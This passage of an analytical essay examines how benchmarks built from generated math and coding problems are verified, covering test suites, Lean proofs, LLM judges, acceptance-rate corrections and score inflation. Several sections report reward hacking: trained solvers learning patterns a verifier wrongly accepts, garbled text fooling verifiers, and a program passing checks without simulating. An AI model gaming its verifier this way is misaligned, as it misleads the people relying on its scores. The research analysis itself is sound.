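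The best scores don't rule this out. With five wrong programs, a perfect model would score 83.3 percent on the 2024 variants, and the best of the 16 models scored 81.3. With three wrong programs, the limit for 2025 would be 90 percent, and the best model scored 88.3. Cheng and colleagues offer the difference between the two years as evidence that models know the older contest, but it could then be explained by 2024 having two more faulty programs than 2025.

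The Beyond-AIME results, however, are evidence against this explanation. That benchmark has harder seeds, and the language model needed more attempts to convert them, so you would expect at least as many faulty programs there. If one in six had been wrong, the average score would have fallen by 8 or 9 points, but it fell by 1.0. Some variants may have been easier than their seeds, as the tiny chip grid suggests, and offset part of the loss, but they would have had to offset most of it. Familiarity with the 2024 contest is still the more likely explanation for most of the drop on that contest. The seed check alone can't establish this, and solving the 60 variants by hand would be a much better test.

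### What a program shows by passing its tests

A test suite checks a program on many inputs instead of one, but passing shows only that the program produced the expected outputs for those inputs within the time limit. He et al. reported that 60 percent of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, and they use an example to explain why random inputs miss so many errors.

The problem concerns a tree, a network that branches out from a root without forming loops. Each link has a length, and the program must add up the distances from every node to the root. A slow program walks from each node to the root and adds the lengths one by one. In a random tree these walks are short, so 100,000 nodes take a few million steps at most. But if the tree is a single chain, the average walk covers 50,000 links and the program needs about 5 billion steps. A random generator will almost never produce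 a chain, so the slow program passes unless somebody thinks to test one.

*HardTestGen* therefore asks a language model to describe flawed programs that someone might write, identify inputs that would make them fail, and write code that generates such inputs. To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues submitted programs to the websites that originally hosted the problems and treated the verdicts there as the truth. Precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, was on average 11.22 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and up to 40 points higher for more difficult problems.

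Precision depends on the programs as well as on the tests. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and one in ten wrong ones. If half of 100 submitted programs are correct, 50 correct and 5 wrong programs pass, and precision is 91 percent. If only 10 are correct, 10 correct and 9 wrong programs pass, and precision drops to 53 percent. A figure like the 60 percent for APPS therefore describes both the tests and the programs run on them. For the same reason, a pass is weaker evidence on a difficult problem, where fewer of the submitted programs are correct.

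More tests help only if they are the right kind. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's program-writing system, introduced the CodeContests collection and distinguished wrong programs that pass from correct programs that pass although they are too slow. The developers added tests by altering existing inputs and filtered the problems, and their estimate of the rate of wrong programs passing fell from 62 to 4 percent. But according to He and colleagues, 46 percent of passing programs in CodeContests are too slow. Small changes to existing inputs may catch many mistakes in logic without producing the long chain.

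Even carefully prepared test suites accept some incorrect programs. On Codeforces, a contest website, competitors can earn points by finding an input that breaks a rival's program after it has passed the tests. *Codehacks* (2025) collects such inputs, each of which shows that the earlier pass was a false acceptance.

A test suite may also rely on a language model more than it seems to. Some problems accept several outputs, such as the same set of numbers in any order, so a plain text comparison would reject correct programs. These make up 25.4 percent of the problems in He and colleagues' dataset. For each one, a language model writes a small program that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. That program runs the same way every time, so it is still a hard verifier, but its correctness depends on whether the language model understood which differences matter.

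### When the expected answers are wrong

The tests also need correct expected outputs. He et al. run up to eight human-written programs and keep the outputs if two of the programs agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs. Outputs can't be checked this way when there is only one reference program.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write industrial software, such as circuit simulators and accounting systems, from written specifications. For some tasks, they took the expected answers from a reference program they had written. To test a verifier, they ran the reference program through it. The reference program always passes such a test, because the verifier compares the program's outputs with themselves.

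One of these programs had a timing error. Software that controls machines works in repeated cycles, called scans, and the reference program responded one scan too late, contradicting a worked example in the specification. Liu and colleagues noticed only when three language models produced identical logs, each one scan ahead of the reference. Until then, the verifier had been comparing every submission exactly and reliably with a wrong answer. The researchers now recommend including an example worked out by hand, because copying expected values from the reference program doesn't test anything.

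In another task the expected answers were right, but a program could pass without doing the simulation it was meant to do. The agents had to write a program that simulates the flow of a fluid, which normally means dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow from cell to cell. The specification, however, contained exact formulas for the test cases, and one 134-line program evaluated those formulas without using a grid. The program also had to report its divergence, a measure of whether fluid appears or disappears where it shouldn't. It always reported zero, and the verifier used that number instead of calculating the divergence from the flow. After Liu and colleagues renamed one field in the program's output, it passed every check.

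The three strongest models had written real simulations of 477 to 1,560 lines. But the task did not require one, so Liu and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that the scores showed an ability to solve such equations. The verifier had compared the numbers correctly, but the claim also depended on the assumption that only a real simulation could produce them.

### What a formal proof adds

For some problems, a verifier can cover every possible input. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks was to write a program that turns a description of a circuit into a network of logic gates. Their verifier joins the network to the original circuit and adds an output that switches on whenever the two disagree. A solver for logical formulas then looks for an input that switches it on. If the circuit has no memory and the solver proves that no such input exists, the network and the original circuit agree on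 all inputs. A circuit with 64 input wires has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, far more than any test suite could try.

Even so, one circuit passed after the solver had found an input on which it was wrong. The task had 13 designs and a pass mark of 90 percent, so 12 correct designs were enough for full marks. A 10 percent margin makes sense for measurements with rounding errors, but here it meant that a proven fault did not affect the score.

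Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in the Lean file. Someone still has to translate the original question into Lean, and the translation can contain errors that are easy to overlook.

In VeRA's simplest problem, Alice has n apples and gives k of them away. If n and k are declared as natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up), as seems reasonable, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. If a generator didn't check that k is at most n, it could make Alice give away 5 of her 2 apples. Lean would then accept a proof that she has none left, even though the original question makes no sense with those numbers.

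Contradictory assumptions are worse, because everything follows from them. Suppose someone changes the triangle problem so that R = 15 and r = 10. Then OI² = R(R − 2r) would be −75, so no such triangle exists. Lean would accept a proof that AB·AC is 600, and another that it is 601. You can look for this fault by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are consistent.

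Formal statements have the advantage of forcing their author to settle questions that the SymPy check leaves open. One definition in Lean's main mathematical library requires F to have the stated derivative at a given point. Requiring this at every real number rules out −arctan(1/x) as an antiderivative of 1/(1 + x²), because −arctan(1/x) jumps at zero. The library also has a derivative function that returns 0 wherever no derivative exists. With that one, a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 has derivative 0 everywhere, even at the jump, and so passes as an antiderivative of 0. Lean can check proofs about either definition, so someone who knows calculus has to compare the statement with the question.

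## How far can a soft verifier be trusted?

Checking whether a formal statement matches a question in words requires someone who understands both. Where hiring a mathematician to check every problem is too expensive, pipelines use a language model instead. The model sometimes accepts statements that don't match and rejects ones that do, and its error rate depends on the text it is checking.

### Five questions about a new problem

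In the general-mathematics version of VHG, Lai and colleagues put fixed filters before the language model. The filters remove garbled output, solutions with no final answer or with several, near-copies of the seed, and degenerate answers. The rest goes to a judge, the field's usual word for a language model that gives verdicts, which answers five true-or-false questions:

1. Is the new problem well posed and unambiguous, with enough information to determine the answer?
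2. Is the setter's solution correct, and does its final answer match it?
3. Does the final answer cover everything the problem asks for?
4. Is the new problem still recognisably related to the seed?
5. Is it more than a trivial copy?

DeepSeek V3.2 was the judge during the setter's training. According to Lai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 later rechecked only the problems with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9. This excluded the problems that the solver never got right, which are the most likely to be broken.

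The judge reads a finished solution and doesn't have to produce its own. This saves computation, but the judge could be persuaded by a wrong argument. The setter's instructions may make this more likely, because they limit the solution to eight concise sentences and forbid caveats, failed attempts and signs of self-correction, which would all be useful clues for a judge.

The answer to the first question can depend on convention. In one of the paper's sample problems, the setter turned the seed "Fully factor 2x² − 8" into "Fully factor 12x⁴ − 27". With whole-number coefficients, the answer is 3(2x² − 3)(2x² + 3). If you allow square roots, 2x² − 3 factors further into (√2·x − √3)(√2·x + √3). The seed factors as 2(x − 2)(x + 2) either way. Most teachers would expect the whole-number answer, so a judge could reasonably call the new problem unambiguous. But as with VeRA's triangle, the change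 meant to add difficulty also allowed a second interpretation.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can accept subtle errors and underspecified problems, and they claim exact validity only for the integrals. They give no error rates for either judge, so readers can't tell how many of the general problems are invalid.

### Four right out of five

Cheng and colleagues test the judge on every problem it approves. In VeRA-H, where no known answer exists to check the program against, the judge receives each new problem five times, twice with the computed answer and three times with an altered one, in random order. Each time it decides whether the answer is correct, and the problem passes if the judge accepts the computed answer or rejects the altered one in at least four of the five trials.

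A judge that accepts everything gets two trials right and a judge that rejects everything gets three, so neither would pass any problem. A judge that guesses with even odds would pass about 19 percent of problems. If the program's answer is wrong and the judge detects the error, it rejects all five answers, gets three trials right, and the problem is discarded.

The test is weaker if the judge can recognise the computed answer without solving the problem. According to the paper's abstract, the judge has hints from the seed's solution and the program's logic. The judge's prompt is also worded as if it included the reasoning of the model that wrote the program, but the printed code passes on only the question and a candidate answer. A judge that sees the program's logic can follow it to the computed answer, accept that answer and reject the others, even if the program solves a different problem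 from the one in the text.

Cheng and colleagues checked the filter on 50 randomly chosen AIME variants, which PhD students in scientific subjects verified independently:

| Trials the judge must get right | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

The paper gives 14 of 50 as 22 percent, but the correct figure is 28 percent. They chose the threshold of four because the stricter one threw away too many good problems.

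One false acceptance in 50 is a rate of 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 10.7 percent. Zero in 50 is compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent. The two thresholds differ by only one false acceptance, so the check doesn't establish how much safer the stricter one is, though it does show that the stricter one rejects many good problems.

Even these rough rates probably don't carry over to harder sources. The judge is GPT-5, according to the paper's pipeline diagram. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 90 percent on the 2024 AIME problems, 68 percent on Beyond-AIME and 40 percent on AMO-Bench, all of which supplied seeds for VeRA-H. Recognising a correct answer is much harder for a judge that usually can't find one itself.

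*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes similar results for a judge that worked without reference answers. The judge rejected 49.0 percent of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model writing them got stronger.

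VeRA-H's judge rejected 44.0 percent of the candidates that reached it. Cheng and colleagues audited 50 of these rejections by hand and concluded that some were good problems too hard for the judge, but they did not report how many. If many were, the judge filters out the hardest valid problems, which may partly explain why the hardened variants of AMO-Bench were easier than the seeds.

### Code that rests on an opinion

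Cheng and colleagues describe VeRA-H's labels as certified by programs and emphasise that the judge never sets an answer. This is accurate, because each reference answer comes from running code and the judge can only reject problems. But the judge is the only check on whether the code matches the question, since the seed check works only in the equivalent mode.

If the new text states a condition that the program ignores and the judge misses the omission, no later step in the pipeline can catch it. The labels are then wrong as often as the programs the judge accepts, even if the arithmetic in those programs is exact.

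The consequences of a wrong verdict depend on how many problems come from one program. For the published sets, Cheng and colleagues took at most two hardened variants from each attempt at writing a program, and the judge examined those variants. They also recommend sampling new problems from the same programs later, and these new problems would rely entirely on the judge's earlier verdict.

Some of VeRA's "equivalent" problems rely on an even softer verifier. No program can compute the answers to most questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a strong model tries each rewritten question several times, and VeRA keeps the question if most attempts give the expected answer. This produced 871 variants from 198 seeds. The 16 models that Cheng and colleagues tested averaged 79.3 percent on the seeds and 79.4 percent on the variants, which the paper treats as a sign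 that rewriting does no harm. But the filter favours questions that a strong model can answer, so it could have raised the scores on the variants and hidden a drop.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

A judge's acceptance rate is not the share of valid problems, but you can get from one to the other if you know how often the judge errs. Its sensitivity is the share of valid problems that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of invalid problems that it rejects. The accepted problems consist of valid ones that the judge recognised and invalid ones that it missed:

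accepted share = sensitivity · valid share + (1 − specificity) · (1 − valid share)

Solving for the valid share gives

valid share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

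If a judge accepts 95 percent of valid problems and 30 percent of invalid ones, its specificity is 0.70. If it accepts 80 percent of a pool, the valid share of that pool is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or 76.9 percent. In a pool of 1,000 problems, the judge accepts about 731 of the 769 valid ones and 69 of the 231 invalid ones, so 8.7 percent of the problems it accepts are invalid.

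Specificity is usually hard to measure precisely, because you need invalid problems to measure it and a decent pipeline doesn't produce many. Suppose the judge's 70 percent specificity comes from rejecting 14 out of 20 invalid problems. The 95 percent interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. At the lower end, 63 percent of the pool would be valid and 25 percent of the accepted problems would be broken. At the upper end, those figures would be 82 and 2.7 percent.

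According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. In the example the denominator is 0.65, so an error of one percentage point in the accepted share becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the valid share. If the judge rejected only 20 percent of invalid problems, the denominator would be 0.15 and the same error would become almost 7 points.

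The correction also assumes that the judge's error rate is the same on the new problems as on the sample where you measured it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is unusually open about this. Its judge decided whether two items from different reviews were similar, and was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, which were absent from the sample. They call the assumption "plausible but untested".

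The assumption is less plausible for a trained setter. VHG rewards its setter for every difficult problem the judge accepts, valid or not. If training works, the invalid problems the setter still writes will increasingly be ones the judge accepts. Specificity measured before training would then overstate the judge's specificity afterwards.

VeRA's human check doesn't supply the numbers for the formula, because Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 variants were invalid. If there were two, the judge missed half of them. If there were ten, it missed a tenth. You can still use the formula to see what the 44.0 percent rejection rate might mean. Both rows below assume a specificity of 90 percent, and all the error rates are made up for illustration:

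| Sensitivity | Valid share of the pool | Invalid among accepted | Valid among 50 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 55% | 8% | about 4 |
| 65% | 84% | 3% | about 33 |

In the first row, the model that writes the programs is wrong almost half the time. In the second row, it does fairly well, but the judge rejects a third of the valid problems. Cheng and colleagues audited 50 rejections but did not publish how many of the rejected problems were valid. That number could have distinguished the two cases.

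### How well judges find mistakes

Measuring a judge properly takes a lot of human work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from mathematics olympiads. Most were open-ended and called for a written argument, which a program can't check against a stored number. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them. Mathematical experts then spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, including several rounds of review. They marked 58 percent of the steps as correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

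Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on these steps. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it catches. GPT-5 did best with 86.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a judge that accepts everything.

They also report the harmonic mean of the same two rates, which is low whenever either rate is low. Together the two averages determine the rates themselves. The table shows them for five judges, on the assumption that the higher rate is the one for accepting correct steps, which fits the paper's description of its results:

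| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker judges rejected almost nothing. On a set of mostly correct solutions, they would agree with humans very often, so a judge's agreement rate means little unless you know how many mistakes the set contained. For the last judge in the table, the denominator of the correction formula would be about 0.09, so its acceptance rate would carry hardly any information about validity.

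In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, marked the step correct without mentioning the gap. A setter's solution can have the same fault, and VHG's eight-sentence limit leaves little room for the missing argument.

Extra computation helped much more when the judge used it to reason for longer than when it used it to answer several times and take a majority vote. With gpt-oss-20B, voting among up to 16 quick verdicts hardly improved on a single one. This matters for VeRA, whose five trials put questions about the same problem to the same model. Repeated trials can average out random errors, but an error that comes from misunderstanding the problem will probably recur in every trial.

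Pandit and colleagues also ask whether checking a solution is easier than writing one. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model wrote correctly with the share of its own steps that it judged accurately. The share judged accurately was consistently higher, which they find encouraging. This is a weak test, though, because a judge could make the two shares equal without checking anything. If it marked every step correct, it would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right. A higher share shows that the judge found some mistakes, which is less than one would want from a verifier.

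These models are from 2025, and the GPT-5.4 that rechecked VHG's problems is newer and presumably better. But setters improve too, and all three judges that Pandit and colleagues compared across proof-writing models caught the weakest model's mistakes most easily. The results also concern proofs by models that were trying to solve a problem. A judge at admission must also assess the problem's wording, which *Hard2Verify* doesn't test.

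### Rules or models for grading

Language models also grade answers, though fixed rules can do this when the answer is short. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o judged which responses matched the reference answers, and its judgments agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000.

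When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But they accepted only 86 percent of correct answers on average, and 78 percent on the most challenging set. They can fail to match equivalent forms, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write.

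A language model can recognise many of these forms, so Huang and colleagues let the rules decide first and passed only the rejected answers to a small model. A solver trained with this combination averaged 57.3 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent with the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trained solvers with both kinds of verifier and found that a strong model matters most when the answers are difficult to check.

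Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the small model by training it as a verifier. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, 73 percent of those it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent, and it recognised 62 percent of the correct answers, up from 49 percent. Yet the solver trained with this better verifier reached only 55.6 percent, because it had learned to earn rewards by producing patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted as correct. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, but fooled those that gave only a verdict much less often.

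Soft verifiers can be too lenient or too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on a standard mathematics set, where a rule-based checker accepted none. They also cite a model trained to score mathematics that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. Trusting a particular verifier therefore requires measuring both rates on the kind of material it will check.

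The failed training run is also a reason for caution when using a soft verifier to admit problems. The verifier had improved on a fixed sample but got worse results once another model was being trained to satisfy it. VHG's setter is similarly trained to satisfy its judge. Bringing in GPT-5.4 afterwards is a sensible precaution because the setter never trained against that model and so could not learn its particular weaknesses.

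### When everyone makes the same mistake

A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the earlier pool of 1,000 problems, one judge accepted 69 of the 231 invalid problems. If a second judge had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, only 21 invalid problems would get past both, and the invalid share of accepted problems would fall from 8.7 to 2.9 percent. If both judges accepted the same invalid problems, all 69 would still get through.

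Real judges seem to be closer to the second case than one would expect from their number. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they tend to share conventions and accept the same wrong arguments.

The pipelines also use the same models in several roles. In VeRA, GPT-5 wrote the programs and judged them, and it was among the models that Cheng and colleagues later tested on the resulting problems. In VHG, DeepSeek models supplied the setter's first examples and judged its problems during training, and the setter and the solver began as the same model. This does not prove that errors got through, but it makes agreement among these models weaker evidence.

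*Hard2Verify* gives some evidence of how models grade their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of mistakes in Gemini's solutions, so the subtlety of those mistakes may explain Gemini's poor result on its own work. Both models did, however, accept correct steps more often when they had written the steps themselves.

A shared mistake can also be invisible in the scores. Suppose the setter and the judge both overlook one reading of a problem. If the solver takes that reading, its attempts fail and the problem seems difficult, but the low pass rate gives somebody a reason to look at it. If the solver overlooks that reading too, it passes, so the problem seems valid and easy, and the high pass rate gives no reason to look further.

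### A valid problem that got easier

Even a judge that always assessed validity correctly would not establish whether a new problem is harder than its seed. VHG instructs its setter to add at least one real inference, but it tells the judge, "Do not require the variant to be harder." It relies on the solver's pass rate to measure difficulty. One of the challenge problems that Lai and colleagues print shows what can happen as a result, though the analysis here is not from their paper.

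The seed concerns a triangle with angles A, B and C and opposite sides a, b and c. It gives two equations,

tan((B − C)/2) · tan(A/2) = 1/29

tan((C − A)/2) · tan(B/2) = 1/27

and asks for tan((A − B)/2) · tan(C/2). The setter kept all of this and added that a/13 = b/15.

The law of tangents turns each of these products into a ratio of sides. For the one in the question,

tan((A − B)/2) · tan(C/2) = (a − b)/(a + b)

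In the seed, you first have to apply the law to the two given equations. The first becomes (b − c)/(b + c) = 1/29, so b/c = 15/14. The second becomes (c − a)/(c + a) = 1/27, so c/a = 14/13. So the sides are in the ratio a : b : c = 13 : 15 : 14, and the answer is (13 − 15)/(13 + 15) = −1/14.

The added condition, a/13 = b/15, was already true, so it rules out no triangles and leaves the answer unchanged. But it lets you skip both given equations and put 13 and 15 straight into the last formula to get −1/14. The new problem is valid, but it is easier than the seed for anyone who knows the law of tangents.

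Under the rubric's fifth question, any real mathematical modification is enough. A judge could have objected that adding a redundant condition is not a real modification, but would have had to work out the side ratios to see that the condition was redundant.

None of the sampled attempts by Qwen3-4B-Base solved the new problem. The model may not know the law of tangents, in which case it would struggle with the seed too, and the setter's change didn't cause the failure. Or the reference answer may be wrong. Swapping a and b, for example, gives 1/14. Lai and colleagues print the problem without its reference answer, so we can't tell from the paper which explanation is right.

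Knowing the seed's pass rate would help in judging the stored answer. During its reinforcement learning, the setter worked from seeds that the solver got right at least 75 percent of the time. If this triangle was one of them, adding a helpful condition lowered the pass rate from at least 75 percent to zero, and the stored answer would be the first thing to check. *BenchEvolver*'s rule of keeping only tasks with a lower pass rate than the seed wouldn't catch a wrong stored answer.

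The paper's other general-mathematics challenge does add something to its seed problem. The seed asks how many ways three planes can take off one at a time from two runways, which is 3! · 2³ = 48. The new version has four planes and requires each runway to have at least one takeoff. This rules out the two assignments that send every plane to the same runway, so the count is 4! · (2⁴ − 2) = 336. The solver failed all its sampled attempts at this problem too, so its pass rate is the same as the triangle problem's.

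## How can generated problems inflate a capability score?

A set of valid problems with correct reference answers can still produce a score that is too high. The solver may have trained on problems from the same generator, which is the cause with the strongest evidence. The grader may also accept wrong answers, the developers may have used the test to choose between versions of their model, or a model closely related to the solver may have generated the test.

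### Training and testing on one generator's problems

The clearest measurement is from 2019. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to find integrals. They needed tens of millions of examples with answers and generated them in three ways:

- **Forward:** draw a random function, ask SymPy to integrate it, and keep the pair if SymPy succeeds.
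- **Backward:** draw a random function, differentiate it, and ask for the integral of the derivative.
- **By parts:** take two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g. If the integral of f·G is already known, the rule ∫F·g = F·G − ∫f·G gives the integral of F·g.

They then tested each model on new problems from all three generators. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's 50 highest-rated answers was correct.

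| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The backward-trained model couldn't integrate x⁵ sin x, a routine exercise, even though its score on the backward test made it look as if it had practically mastered integration. The answer has six terms with coefficients up to 120. The generator drew functions to differentiate with at most 15 operations and constants between −5 and 5, so it would hardly ever have produced that one. Backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, while forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50. According to Lample and Charton, the backward-trained model had learned that integrating makes expressions shorter.

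The choice of generator can reverse a ranking. Lample and Charton's model solved 99.6 percent of 500 backward problems, and Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, solved 84.0 percent. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that these results don't separate timeouts from other failures, but timeouts explain only about three of Mathematica's 16 lost points. The type of problem matters more than timeouts do. SymPy solved only 30 percent of the backward problems, but it would score 100 percent on forward problems because it supplied their answers. The backward-trained model scored 27.5 percent on forward problems.

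The computer scientist Ernest Davis compared the system to "the worst possible student in a calculus class". According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020), which quotes him, he meant that the model can handle the symbols because it has seen so many examples, but doesn't understand the concepts. The paper replies that the model is at least more dedicated and adaptable than the worst student.

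The table gives some support to both sides. The x⁵ sin x failure fits Davis's description well. But adding by-parts problems to its training data doubled the backward-trained model's score on forward problems, even though it hadn't trained on any forward problems. The forward-trained model also solved some integrals that SymPy couldn't, such as that of x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1, which is x² tan x + x. SymPy had supplied all of that model's training answers, so the model must have learned something beyond what SymPy can do.

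A model trained on all three kinds of problem scored high on all three tests. According to *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), this probably does not cure the overfitting, because the model may have learned each generator's patterns. The paper also describes the training and test expressions as far too similar. Problems from a fourth generator, left out of training, would be a better test.

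These gaps probably aren't the same size in current language models, which are trained on calculus textbooks before they see any generated integrals, whereas Lample and Charton's model had no earlier training. But a pipeline that trains a solver on one setter's problems and tests it on more problems from the same setter has the same weakness, and a high score can't show whether the solver has improved at anything else.

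### When the grader accepts wrong answers

The formula for a judge's acceptance rate also works for grading. If p is the share of problems the model really solves, a the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and r the share of correct ones it rejects, then

reported score = p · (1 − r) + (1 − p) · a

With 10 percent false acceptance and 5 percent false rejection, this gives:

| True score | Reported score |
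|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

False acceptances and false rejections cancel at a true score of a/(a + r), here two thirds. Above that, the reported score is lower than the true score. False acceptance inflates scores most on difficult tests, because most answers to them are wrong and could be accepted by mistake. A model with a true score of 20 percent solves twice as many problems as one at 10 percent, but their reported scores would be 27 and 18.5 percent.

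These error rates are illustrative, and a real grader's rates can change with the difficulty of the problems. If a grader wrongly rejected half of the correct answers and still accepted 10 percent of the wrong ones, a true score of 40 percent would be measured as 26 percent, and a true score of 10 percent would be measured as 14 percent, which is still too high.

False acceptances inflate a score much more when a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts passes. Suppose a model has eight attempts at a problem it can't solve, and the grader has a 10 percent chance of accepting each wrong answer. If the grader's errors are independent, at least one attempt will pass 57 percent of the time. With such a grader, a score based on Lample and Charton's 50 answers per problem would have been almost meaningless, but they checked the answers by differentiation, which should rarely accept a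 wrong one.

Training can change the false acceptance rate if the grader that scores the test, or a similar one, also supplies the reward. Suppose the true score stays at 10 percent while the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 10 to 30 percent. The reported score would then rise from 18.5 to 36.5 percent without any gain in ability.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that models trained against an imperfect verifier can learn to pass its checks without doing the task it was supposed to verify. How often this happens is less clear. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two conflicting accounts. In one, training still works despite a fair amount of verifier error, and any exploitation comes from behavior the model already had. In the other, training amplifies the errors.

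*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a mostly mathematical paper on training with a verifier's verdicts as the reward, shows that the average reward can rise during training while performance on the intended task falls. It also proves that even a complete record of the training may not be enough to determine the true share of correct answers. Its proposed correction needs additional information from an audit that labels some of the responses as correct or incorrect.

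### Choosing a version by its test score

Developers usually train several versions of a model and compare them. If they use the same test to choose a version and to produce the score they publish, they will tend to pick a version that was lucky on that test.

Suppose ten versions of a model can each solve 50 percent of all problems of a certain kind, and each takes a test of 100 such problems. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If their scores vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 58 percent on average. With 1,000 problems, it would score about 52 percent. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail the same problems, so the effect should be smaller. But developers can also make many more than ten comparisons during a project, often without keeping count.

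Lai and colleagues disclose that they had access to intermediate benchmark results while developing VHG. They chose which version of each model to keep by its reward on separate validation problems, which avoids the most direct way of overfitting to the benchmark. The benchmark results could still have influenced other decisions, such as whether to run another round. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, so the disclosure shows only that the score could have been inflated.

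The same paper's results for R-Zero show how much a score can depend on which training round is reported. R-Zero scored 7.1, 7.7 and 4.2 percent on the 2025 AIME after its first, second and third rounds. Reporting the best round instead of the last would nearly double the score. Some of that difference may be a real decline in the third round, but it's hard to tell with only 30 problems. Lai and colleagues used R-Zero's best overall round for their main comparisons, so any selection effect favoured R-Zero over their own method.

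A generator can help with this, because you can draw new problems after choosing the model and report only the score on those. But if the developers spent months tuning the model to problems from that generator, the new problems will share whatever patterns the model has learned.

### When a model's relative wrote the test

A model might do unusually well on problems written by an earlier or sibling model from the same developer. The two models share much of their training, so they may prefer the same methods and read ambiguous sentences the same way. In VeRA's triangle problem, "the angle between IA and OI" allowed two answers, and a model related to the one that wrote the problem would be more likely to pick the reading that the stored answer assumes.

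Cheng and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison, although they did not set out to measure this. GPT-5 wrote and judged VeRA's hardened problems, and three of the 16 models tested were from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and the chat version of GPT-5.1. The averages below, calculated here from the published scores, give the change in percentage points from the seeds to the new problems. "Hardest" refers to the one variant per seed that the judge picked as the most difficult.

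| Seeds | Hardened: OpenAI models | Hardened: other 13 | Hardest: OpenAI models | Hardest: other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond-AIME | +6.5 | −0.9 | +3.3 | −6.1 |
| AMO-Bench | +13.9 | +10.6 | +9.6 | +5.9 |
| AIME 2024, second paper | −9.4 | −18.9 | −18.1 | −28.2 |

The OpenAI models did better than the others in all six comparisons. On the hardest Beyond-AIME variants, all three OpenAI models scored higher than they had on the seed problems, while the other 13 models scored lower. GPT-5 gained 9.6 points on the hardened Beyond-AIME problems, more than any other model.

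This is suggestive, but the comparison has no control. The OpenAI models may be better at unfamiliar problems, or may have benefited less from having seen the seeds. The six comparisons also overlap, since each "hardest" variant comes from the candidates for the same seed. On AMO-Bench, a Qwen model from Alibaba, which had no part in making the problems, gained the most.

If there is an advantage, the judge may contribute as much to it as the setter. The judge rejects some good problems that are hard for GPT-5, and probably rejects a larger share of those that are hard for GPT-5's relatives than of those that are hard only for other models.

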